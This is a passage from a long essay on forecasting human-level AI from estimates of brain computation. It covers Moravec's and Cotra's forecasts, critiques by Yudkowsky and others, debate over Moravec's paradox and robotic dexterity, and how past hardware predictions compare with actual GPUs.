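Lanier's complaint applies to programs that people write by hand, like the Windows operating system he joked about. It applies less to machine learning, where the hand-written part can be short and training supplies the rest. Moravec had already described this change in programs that read text and recognise speech. Still, faster chips don't remove the need for someone to invent a training method that suits the task.

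The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. If an algorithm is bad, he wrote, a faster computer only gets to the wrong answer sooner. He thought nobody yet knew how to make a really intelligent machine, even with a computer the size of the universe. Russell accepted that faster machines had helped researchers by shortening their experiments. Moravec had noticed the same effect and concluded that hardware determined how fast AI progressed, but Russell thought software was holding AI back.

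### Yudkowsky's objection to brain-based dates

Yudkowsky developed the objection most fully in a 2021 essay, written as an imaginary debate with forecasters from Moravec to Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews the essay and many of the replies. Yudkowsky begins with Moravec, who estimated in a 1988 book that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by about 2010. Human-level AI did not follow when supercomputers reached it. Astral Codex Ten dates that milestone to 2008, although Japan's Earth Simulator had passed 10¹³ in 2002.

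Yudkowsky thinks the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but nobody knows how to graph the other two. The date formula treats the number of operations required as fixed. Yudkowsky thinks this number keeps falling as people learn more, at a rate nobody can measure, and that nobody can infer its current value from the brain.

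Yudkowsky illustrated this objection with energy. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts that a brain uses, because brains and computers obviously use energy in different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how a brain computes.

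Astral Codex Ten adds an example of how precise such a forecast can look. A scientist in 1858 wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The moon travels through space, and the scientist estimates that it is about 350,000 metres across, a tenth of its true size. The largest ship is about 200 metres long, and ships double in length every 18 years or so. Then

18 years × log₂(350,000 ÷ 200) ≈ 194 years,

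so spaceships arrive in 2052, the same year as Cotra's median for transformative AI. The arithmetic is fine, and a better estimate of the moon's size would not help. The mistake is to think that spaceflight depends on the size of ships, when what people needed was rockets.

Computation is a better choice than a ship's length, since every AI program has to compute. Yudkowsky himself compared brains with chips. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times per second, so a brain has to do a great deal in parallel. A fast processor can do the same work one step at a time, but slow processors can't always divide up work whose steps depend on each other. For this and other reasons, he was confident that a good enough design could match a person with fewer operations than the brain uses.

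Yudkowsky thought brain-based methods revealed very little about when AI would arrive, but he also expected it sooner than Cotra did, mainly because he expected someone to find an approach that needed less computation. These opinions are in slight tension, because if the brain's computation implies nothing about dates, it is hard to see how he could know that Cotra's date was too late. He raised this problem in the essay and admitted it had some merit, but answered that the two opinions were separate.

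### Replies from Cotra, Karnofsky and others

Cotra estimated the cost of one route to advanced AI without assuming that people would take it. She argued that by the time one workable route becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, therefore saw her dates as a rough upper limit on when advanced AI would arrive. Cotra used them as a central estimate, because obstacles other than computing power might cause delays.

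Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. The limit holds only if the route works at all, and he suspected that it didn't. He expected networks like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to stop improving not far beyond its level, however large people made them. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, but developers have also changed how they design and train these models, so the improvement isn't a clean test of his prediction.

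Karnofsky also answered the comparison with watts, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He would be interested in a forecast based on power consumption if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if machines had started to see and recognise speech just as their consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thought both were true of computation. This is a good reason to prefer operations to watts, but it depends on the history of AI, so someone who knew only about the brain could not have used it.

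Paul Christiano offered another kind of evidence by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts. Astral Codex Ten found the comparison reassuring because nature usually did better by some finite factor, which a forecaster could include as a margin of error. However, the estimates spanned five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, which corresponds to about 25 years at an 18-month doubling time.

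Yudkowsky's most specific criticism was of Cotra's assumption that better methods would halve the required computation every two to three years. He calculated that if this had been true since 2006, the methods of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017. He thought this was plainly wrong, because researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers, and extra computing power would not have made up for that.

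One of the commenters, Mark Xu, suggested that both of them could be partly right if each method benefits from extra computing power only up to a point. A new method may do little better than the old one on a small computer, but keep improving on bigger machines where the old one has stopped. Researchers would then have little reason to look for the new method until they had a bigger machine. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, also thought that new approaches tend to appear once researchers have enough computing power to experiment with them. He pointed out that the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few orders of magnitude. This is close to Moravec's view that hardware determines how fast AI progresses.

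Chess provides some evidence for each side. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program, Stockfish 8. Someone with modern software could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computing, and someone with modern hardware could have spent well over 1,000 times less. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard, but software mattered much more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could not reach it on any realistic computer. Which comparison applies to human-level AI depends on whether existing methods can reach it with more computing power, and in 2021 nobody knew whether they could.

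Other defenders argue that brain-based forecasts fit past progress. Karnofsky thought that Moravec's 1988 forecast would look impressive even if transformative AI took until about 2060, because most people had assumed it was far off. Cotra compared AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation, and judged DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program about as impressive as a honeybee. Astral Codex Ten questioned how the two could be compared, since they do different things.

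The same problem arose in a later forecast, which compared VPT, an OpenAI network that plays Minecraft, to a cat and described it as playing as well as expert humans. Its author withdrew the second claim after an organiser of a Minecraft AI contest objected in the comments. Forecasters can easily adjust comparisons like these to fit their forecasts, because there is no agreed scale that covers both the animal and the program. The comparisons are more useful for vision, where researchers can show a network and a monkey the same pictures and compare the results.

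### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Yudkowsky thought nobody could measure how hard it is to find the program. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that it is hopelessly hard, and presented a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable.

A problem is intractable if every method of solving it takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The proof shows that the learning problem is NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable.

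The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour. Each one pairs a situation s, described in n bits, with something a person might do in it. Out of all the possible behaviours B, a smaller set Bₛ counts as human-like in that situation. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

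The fraction is the score a program would get by choosing at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, provided it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of n, and Dr Ingenia may fail on most attempts. The examples contain no errors, and any learning method is allowed, including ones nobody has invented yet. van Rooij and colleagues also assume that a suitable program exists, and their result holds even if that program runs fast, because the difficulty is entirely in finding it.

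The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples that each pair a string of bits with one further bit. The solver is also promised that either some short, fast program predicts the further bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that deciding which is true is intractable.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it several times on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting programs on new ones. If the best program did noticeably better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. Either way, the solver would have quickly solved an intractable puzzle, so the fast learning method can't exist.

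van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys", which may seem human in casual use but will make errors in exponentially many situations. They apply the same conclusion to broad abilities like language, reasoning and perception.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof doesn't support that conclusion. Dr Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but in the proof they may come from any source that a fast process can sample. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn from every such source, and computer scientists had known something very similar since the 1980s.

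A cipher, which scrambles messages with a secret key, can be a short and fast program, but without the key its output looks random, and no known method can learn to predict it. Human behaviour has far more visible structure. For instance, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules. Nobody has shown that human behaviour as a whole is as hard to learn as a cipher.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would class easy tasks as intractable. The mathematics would not change if "human-like behaviour" were replaced with "labelling the photographs in ImageNet", the collection on which AlexNet succeeded in 2012. Guerzhoy's even simpler example is learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. That task stays easy however large the pictures are, but the argument would imply that it is intractable. This example also addresses the possible reply that ImageNet photographs have a fixed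 size, while the theorem is about how difficulty grows with size.

A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for inductive biases, the assumptions built into a learning method that make some patterns easier for it to find. AlexNet's design suited photographs, for example, and a different design might suit human behaviour. A defender of the proof could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are impossible to learn from. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and that learning may become much easier if the training data includes their intermediate steps.

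None of this proves that machines can learn to behave like people with a practical amount of computation, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. Children show that learning human behaviour is feasible for something that starts with a human brain. The computation needed to find an equally good starting point for a machine is still missing from the table.

### The premise that a date needs

None of these objections refutes Carlsmith's claim that about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain, given the right program. Yudkowsky thought even less would be enough. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a suitable program exists, and dispute only that anyone could find it by learning from data. To refute Carlsmith, a critic would have to show that the brain does more computation than he estimates.

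To get from an estimate of the brain's computation to a date for human-level AI, a forecaster has to add a premise about how people find programs. Moravec assumed that researchers find them by trial and error, at roughly the pace their computers improve. Cotra assumed that training a large enough network would work, and that better methods would steadily reduce the computation it required. Both assumptions can be tested against the history of AI, but more precise measurements of the brain would do little to support either.

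Varying the numbers in a model isn't enough to show how much a forecast depends on this premise. Astral Codex Ten changed the weights on the anchors in Cotra's spreadsheet, the growth of the economy, the largest affordable budget and the rates at which hardware and methods improve, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Opinion has since moved further, towards earlier dates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra was right about the benefits of scaling up, but that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Most dates now discussed fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and the people who expect a longer wait are mainly those who think current methods will fail.

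## The objection from perception and bodily skill

Moravec himself gave the best-known reason to expect some programs to be much harder to find than others. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. If he was right, a forecaster can't assume that all human abilities will arrive together once the hardware is fast enough. A machine that performs as many operations per second as a brain might prove theorems for decades before anyone gets it to clear a table.

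### Why seeing and moving feel easy

Moravec (1991) recounts in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. A few years later, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to cameras and robot arms. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, two desk-sized computers built at Carnegie Mellon University could play chess well enough to rank among the world's top 100 players, but a robot that found and moved the pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

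Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on how well they saw and moved, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for those tasks. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had thousands of times less opportunity to improve it. Seeing feels easy because our brains are so well adapted to it, and people rarely notice how good they are at it because everyone else can do it too. People are bad at arithmetic, but they didn't notice this until they could compare themselves with computers.

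Marvin Minsky made a related point in *The Society of Mind* (1986): "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Most people can explain how to do long division, but not how they recognise a friend's face. This was a serious problem when programmers wrote every rule by hand, because they could only write down what somebody could describe.

Machine learning removes the need to write the rules, but machines can still have trouble learning unconscious skills. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that language models learn from what people write, and nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. The company, which trains programs to control robots, therefore sees the paradox as largely a shortage of data. That view suits its business, since the company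 can collect more data, but the view does explain why skills that people can't describe have remained difficult for machines that learn.

Moravec tried to put numbers on the gap in 1991. He judged the average computer to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so closing a millionfold gap would take

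20 years × log(1,000,000) ÷ log(1,000) = 40 years,

or until about 2031. Moravec wrote that it would take "less than fifty years". He could therefore believe both in the paradox and in his hardware forecast, because he thought perception was hard for machines mainly for lack of computing power. He also expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" by the time robots caught up.

A thought experiment in Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) suggests that the amount of computing power may not be the whole explanation. When people do arithmetic, tens of billions of neurons that evolved for vision and movement struggle to process about one digit per second. Moravec imagined a mad computer designer rewiring the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations per second. It could then perform

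10¹⁰ circuits × 100 = 10¹² calculations per second,

a million times as many as an early computer. Moravec wanted to show that early computers looked powerful only because people are so bad at arithmetic. But the example also shows how much depends on organisation, since the same tissue could process one digit per second or do a trillion calculations. A computer might similarly have plenty of operations per second and see very badly until someone finds a good way to organise them.

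### Building intelligence from the bottom up

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought AI researchers were wrong to work on reasoning before perception. In 1990 most of them wrote programs that reasoned from descriptions of named objects and their relations, such as a box and the bananas hanging above it. They assumed that a vision program would eventually supply these descriptions. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) doubted that any single description would suit every task. A robot needs to know where the bananas are to reach them, but it needs quite different information to decide whether they are rotten.

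Brooks proposed instead that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical actions. He wrote that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot built this way can keep sensing its surroundings and so has less need for a detailed internal model of them.

Like Moravec, Brooks appealed to evolution. He dated the first vertebrates to around 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. Humans have therefore existed for less than half a percent of the time vertebrates have. He inferred from these dates that language, expert knowledge and reasoning are "all rather simple" once a creature can sense its surroundings and move around in them.

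Brooks recognised that progress might instead have sped up because symbols had evolved, in which case AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the slow part. He replied that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That was fair evidence about the robots of 1990, but the sample was small. A skill that took a long time to evolve also isn't necessarily a hard problem, because natural selection has no goal and earlier animals may have had little use for the skill.

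Brooks's robots are relevant to hardware forecasts because they needed so little computation. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars that avoided obstacles and chased moving objects. The program for each fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates and could run at a few hundred steps per second. At 300 steps, that is at most

256 gates × 300 per second ≈ 77,000 gate operations per second.

Moravec expected his first generation of general-purpose robots to need a billion computations per second. Another of Brooks's robots, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so the program that found the can never had to signal the hand that the can was there.

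Brooks and Moravec agreed that sensing and moving were the hard part of intelligence, but Brooks's results suggested that clever design could replace a lot of computing power. However, those results covered only simple behaviour. A robot can pick up drink cans by grabbing whatever passes between its two fingers, but that method would not be enough to button a shirt.

Language models later contradicted part of Brooks's argument by learning to write fluently and answer questions without a body or direct experience of the world, which he had thought a machine would need first. In his 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks includes himself among the researchers this surprised. Text may contain much of what its writers learned through their bodies, but engineers still did not have to build a robot that could get around a kitchen before they built a program that could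 discuss kitchens. Moravec's observation holds up better than Brooks's research programme, since fluent language came before competent household robots.

### Which skills should be hardest

The evolutionary age of a skill can't by itself explain how hard it is for machines. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives communication as a counterexample. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information with each other far faster than people can.

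Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, therefore added a condition. He expects a skill to be hard to reproduce if it is old and animals that were better at it left many more descendants. Natural selection needs both time and pressure. Even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread through bacteria in a laboratory. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old but was under weak pressure, because an animal gains little from communicating well when others of its species communicate badly. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new.

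Erdil's argument also relies on a comparison with current AI. By his estimate, the leading systems already use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data than a person takes in. If their methods were as efficient as the brain's, they would be superhuman at everything. He concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, and since the genome is too small to hold a trained network, evolution must have improved how the brain learns. He acknowledges that this assumes better designs existed for evolution to find. If evolution reached the best design for vision quickly, the hundreds of millions of years that followed would have added little.

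People can't easily observe how strongly selection acted on a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at how much individuals differ in it. One person's metabolism is never ten times as efficient as another's, but one mathematician might well be ten times as productive as another. He believes controlling one's muscles is harder than language, and language is harder than chess. He thinks people rank them the other way because they judge a task to be hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else.

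This sign is less reliable than the two conditions. Erdil says the comparison should be between people with equal training and should be only one signal among many. Surgeons and violinists seem to differ a good deal even after similar training, which would suggest that machines will master their skills early. Small differences can also mean that everyone is equally bad at something. Hardly anyone can memorise a page of random digits at a glance, for example, though any computer can store one.

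From these ideas and the amount of training data available, Erdil predicted which work AI would automate relatively early:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering, which is new, offers no direct evolutionary advantage and has a great deal of published code to learn from
- novels, music and digital art
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely, although he expected AI to assist managers more than replace them, partly for legal and social reasons

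Erdil expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it demands dexterity. He didn't include teachers and pharmacists in this group, even though they usually have to be present, because he didn't think their work needed especially complex perception or movement.

The order has held up well so far for mathematics and software. That supports Erdil's forecast, but it is weaker evidence for the evolutionary explanation, because a forecaster who looked only at the available data would have predicted much the same order. Management would be a better test. It is new and people differ enormously in their ability at it, so the evolutionary explanation suggests that it should be easy to automate, but there is little data to learn from. Vision is ancient and was under strong selection, so the same explanation suggests that recognising objects in photographs should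 be hard to automate. Yet programs improved rapidly once they had a large collection of labelled pictures, so data seems to have mattered more there than evolutionary age.

### The missing sense of touch

If data matters that much, robots might learn to use their hands the way other programs learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write. Brooks argues in a 2025 essay that this comparison overlooks how carefully people prepared the data for those programs.

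A speech program doesn't usually learn from a microphone's raw signal. Engineers might sample the sound 16,000 times per second, boost the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cut the signal into pieces 25 milliseconds long and separate each piece into bands of frequencies. Many of these methods come from telephone engineers, who had worked out what a distant listener needs to hear to understand speech. For pictures, researchers used networks that apply the same detectors everywhere in the image, so a program recognises a cat in the corner as readily as one in the middle. They took that idea from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models were trained on writing, which had already turned language into a sequence of symbols.

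In each case, people had spent decades or centuries learning to record a signal so that someone else could use it at another time and place. They have never done this for touch, so nobody can play back to an apprentice what a watchmaker's fingers feel. Brooks thinks it is "probably dumb" to expect a machine to learn dexterity before anyone can measure and store those sensations.

The human hand collects a lot of information that a video of it leaves out. Its hairless skin has about 17,000 nerve endings that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes. One kind detects the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, and another detects the skin stretching. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure muscle length and force. Neuroscientists have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch.

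Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman lighting a match with and without some of this information. With normal sensation, she took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. She tried again after an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, although she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. Her brain had the same computing power and the same practice as before, but she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took about four times as long.

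Brooks directs his criticism mainly at Figure and Tesla, which were training humanoid robots on videos of people's hands. A video shows where the fingers go but little about how hard they press. He also doubts that these robots are learning the right kind of program. A robot policy turns current sensor readings into the next movement. Brooks suspects that people instead follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust it as they go. He has a commercial interest in this dispute, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and some investors had asked him why it didn't build humanoids.

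The experiment with the match shows that someone who has learned to rely on touch has trouble without it, but not that a machine that never had touch needs it. A commenter on the essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could find the right object in a bag by feel. This is a good reply to companies that promise to replace human workers at every manual task, but many useful tasks take place in full view.

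Some later results also counted against Brooks's view. His essay had cited 15 household tasks, chosen by his colleague Benjie Holson, as examples of dexterity that any eight-year-old has. Within months, a Physical Intelligence robot had done 11 of them without force sensors, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Cameras on its wrists showed how far its rubber fingers and the objects bent, which let it judge force by sight. But its average success rate was 52 percent, and it had learned from people steering it, which gives more suitable data than videos of human hands. Still, touch appears to be less essential for these tasks than Brooks thought.

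### Which estimates the objection affects

Brain-based forecasts take perception into account, since Moravec and Kurzweil both started from tissue that handles the senses or movement. If anything, the forecasts could be criticized for ignoring reasoning. Moravec called his step from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation", but the visual part of his estimate covers the computation needed for an ancient and highly evolved skill.

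What his figure leaves out is the cost of finding the program. By Moravec's own explanation of the paradox, that cost should be greatest for perception and movement, because evolution spent longest on them. To get a sense of its size, suppose that someone had to repeat all of Moravec's 10¹⁸ "survival experiments" in simulation, that each lasted a day (about 10⁵ seconds), and that each animal's brain needed only the 10⁹ operations per second that Moravec assigned to the retina. The search would take

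10¹⁸ experiments × 10⁵ seconds × 10⁹ operations per second = 10³² operations.

A computer that matched Moravec's estimate for the human brain would need 10¹⁸ seconds, or more than 30 billion years, to do all of this work. Engineers don't have to repeat all of it, but a forecaster can't infer how much engineers can skip from the amount of computation needed to run a retina.

Moravec answered this objection in 2000 by comparing the growth of computer memory with the growth of the largest nervous systems, counting one bit for each neuron. Memory had grown about as much in each decade as nervous systems had in each hundred million years, so engineers seemed to be repeating evolution ten million times faster. At that speed, 550 million years of vertebrate evolution would take 55 years. He also thought engineers would need "no great theories or insights", because evolution had succeeded through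 small steps.

The comparison measures size instead of skill. A computer can have as many bits of memory as a fish has neurons and still be unable to do anything a fish does. Moravec acknowledged that matching bits to neurons was arbitrary, but noted that a different match would not change the rate of growth. That rate shows how quickly engineers could build computers with enough memory for a program like an animal's, but not how quickly they could find such a program.

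The table shows which of the two costs each kind of estimate includes.

| Estimate | Running cost of perception and movement | Cost of finding the program |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | Included | Left out |
| Kurzweil, from three brain regions | Included | Left out, then allowed for by adding about a decade |
| Carlsmith, from signals between neurons | Included | Left out |
| Cotra, from a human lifetime | Included | Only what a person learns after birth |
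| Cotra, from evolution | Included | Included, if AI takes as much search as evolution did |
| Zheng and Meister, from behaviour | Left out | Left out |

The objection matters least for Carlsmith's estimate, because he did not predict when human-level AI would arrive. It is a bigger problem for anyone who uses Cotra's lifetime anchor to predict physical skills, which Cotra did not do. A child learns to walk in about a year, but evolution has already prepared the child's body and brain for walking, and the lifetime anchor does not count that preparation.

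An information rate for behaviour is the least useful figure here, because it leaves out all the work the woman's fingertips did in those seven seconds. A forecaster who started from ten bits per second would have no reason to expect picking up a match to be harder than choosing which one to pick up.

### Was the paradox ever tested?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks forecasters should stop using the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it. A proper test would involve taking a broad sample of tasks, measuring how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plotting the results.

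He suspects the pattern comes from the tasks researchers choose to discuss. Judging the brightness of a picture is easy for both people and machines, so nobody finds it interesting. Predicting stock prices or deciphering lost scripts is hard for both, so there is little progress to report. Researchers concentrate on tasks such as playing football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and on tasks such as searching the web, which machines do much better than people.

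A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 tasks are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. Across all 400 tasks, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is zero. If researchers ignore the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the correlation becomes −1, because every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other.

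This is a serious problem for the popular version of the paradox, which holds that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is less of a problem for what Moravec wrote. He compared a small child's perception and movement with an adult's performance at checkers and intelligence tests, and trivial tasks like measuring brightness don't change that comparison. Erdil explicitly rejects the idea that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated. Narayanan hasn't drawn the graph either, so the size of the selection effect is still unknown.

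Narayanan also objects to the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec in the 1970s worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which is supposed to be one of the things machines find hard. He suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

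Moravec would have agreed with much of this. In 1991 he classed common sense as hard for machines, and joked that a medical program without it might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He also described reasoning as a thin layer that works only because much older knowledge supports it. The disagreement is over whether machines can get far with reasoning alone.

Narayanan's essay is out of date on that question. He called AI reasoning "still very much unsolved" in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research, and described superhuman AI reasoning as a myth. The essay was online by February 2026. Later that year, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with his view, at least in mathematics. The results fit Erdil's forecast for mathematics and Moravec's expectation that reasoning programs would become superhuman before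 robots caught up.

Narayanan's explanation of what limits reasoning has held up better. He thought AI might improve slowly at law because it can't write millions of legal arguments and immediately find out which ones are good. Mathematics is different because a computer can check a formal proof step by step. He also expected medical reasoning to be limited by existing medical knowledge. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't imply equal success in law or medicine, and it is even weaker evidence about physical work such as plumbing.

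Narayanan's warning about robots seems to deserve more attention than his doubts about reasoning. People who believe in the paradox may assume that machines will take a long time to master physical work, which he calls "false comfort". Computer vision used to be a standard example of a task that was easy for people and hard for AI. Around 2012 and 2013, programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Nobody could have predicted this from the evolutionary age of vision, and the evolutionary age of physical skills can't rule out a similar jump in robotics.

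The same example gives some support to Moravec's hardware forecast. Narayanan says that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind the new vision programs in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. He says the improvement came only when researchers began running those ideas on graphics chips, which were fast enough to make them work.

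## Was computing power what held AI back?

Moravec thought AI had stalled for thirty years because researchers' computers were too weak, and he expected machines to match people soon after cheap hardware matched the brain. By his estimate that hardware now exists, so we can compare both claims with what has happened since. The comparison is simpler for programs that see, talk and prove theorems than for robots, which also need bodies.

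### When $1,000 bought a brain's worth of operations

In 1998 Moravec forecast that a $1,000 computer would perform 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s. How accurate the forecast was depends on the precision of the arithmetic, because a chip can do more operations per second if each number has fewer bits. Neural networks usually work well with 16 bits or fewer, while many scientific programs need 32 or 64.

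Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card for video games, went on sale for $699 in September 2020. According to Nvidia, it could perform up to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but only 3 × 10¹³ on 32-bit numbers. In January 2025, the $999 RTX 5080 reached 5.6 × 10¹³ on 32-bit numbers, and the $1,999 RTX 5090 reached slightly more than 10¹⁴.

Moravec counted instructions instead of FLOPs. Grace converted his figure with a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers:

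2.3 × (10⁸ MIPS)^0.89 ≈ 3 × 10⁷ million FLOP/s, or 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The table shows how the date changes with the way of counting.

| What the $1,000 machine has to do | Card that does it | Reached by |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers | RTX 3080, $699 | 2020 |
| 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers (Grace's conversion) | RTX 3080, $699 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, for $1,000 in 1998 money | RTX 5090, $1,999 | 2025 |
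| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, for $1,000 in 2025 money | None by January 2025 | Later |

These are peak speeds, and the rest of the computer costs a few hundred dollars more. Even so, Moravec's forecast for processing speed was good. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions by the essayist Gwern Branwen, calls his earlier forecast, from 1988, "remarkably accurate". In it, Moravec predicted that cheap computers would reach 10¹³ operations per second by the 2030s. If anything, this was too cautious, since a $699 card passed that speed in 2017.

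His forecast for memory was much worse. He expected the same machine to hold about 10¹⁴ bytes, but the RTX 3080 had 10¹⁰, or 10,000 times less. At one byte per adjustable number, it could hold a network of at most 10 billion numbers, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses.

In 2020 a $1,000 machine could beat any person at chess or Go, recognise objects in video and transcribe speech. Neither it nor any larger computer could do most of what people do, even at a desk. Grace had described this situation in 2015, when she calculated that renting enough computing power to match Moravec's estimate for the brain already cost only about $3 an hour. If he was right about the brain and hardware mattered far more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". She added that if people were sure they had passed human-level hardware uneventfully, they could rule out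 the idea that hardware was overwhelmingly important.

One could defend that idea by saying that Moravec's estimate was too low. Running 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure, would have cost about $1,000 an hour in 2015. But Kurzweil expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed by about 2020, and in 2025 the RTX 5080 was still 44 times too slow with 16-bit numbers and about 11 times too slow with 4-bit numbers. At one doubling every 1.7 years, the 16-bit gap would close around 2034. Kurzweil had counted on the doubling time getting shorter, but it has grown from about 12 months in Moravec's data for the late 1990s.

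Kurzweil's date for conversation looks better. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, about a decade after the necessary hardware arrived, and language models were conversing fluently well before then. Companies ran them in data centres that cost billions of dollars, so the models did not need the $1,000 machine. Kurzweil therefore seems to have been roughly right about the result but wrong about the hardware that would produce it.

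### What it took to recognise photographs

Moravec's list of vision tasks allows a more specific test. He expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough for finding three-dimensional objects in clutter, and by his own account home computers reached that speed in 2008. Programs that could recognise a wide range of everyday objects in photographs appeared four years later.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet for the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which a program had five guesses at the main object in each picture. Their entry, which combined several networks, missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

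AlexNet had eight layers of artificial neurons and 60 million adjustable numbers. The first five layers passed small detectors over the whole picture. Early detectors responded to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations of these. During training, a procedure called backpropagation worked out how much each number had contributed to an error and adjusted it slightly. These central ideas were more than twenty years old. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a network with detectors of this kind by 1980, Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation in 1986, and LeCun combined the two to read handwritten digits in 1989.

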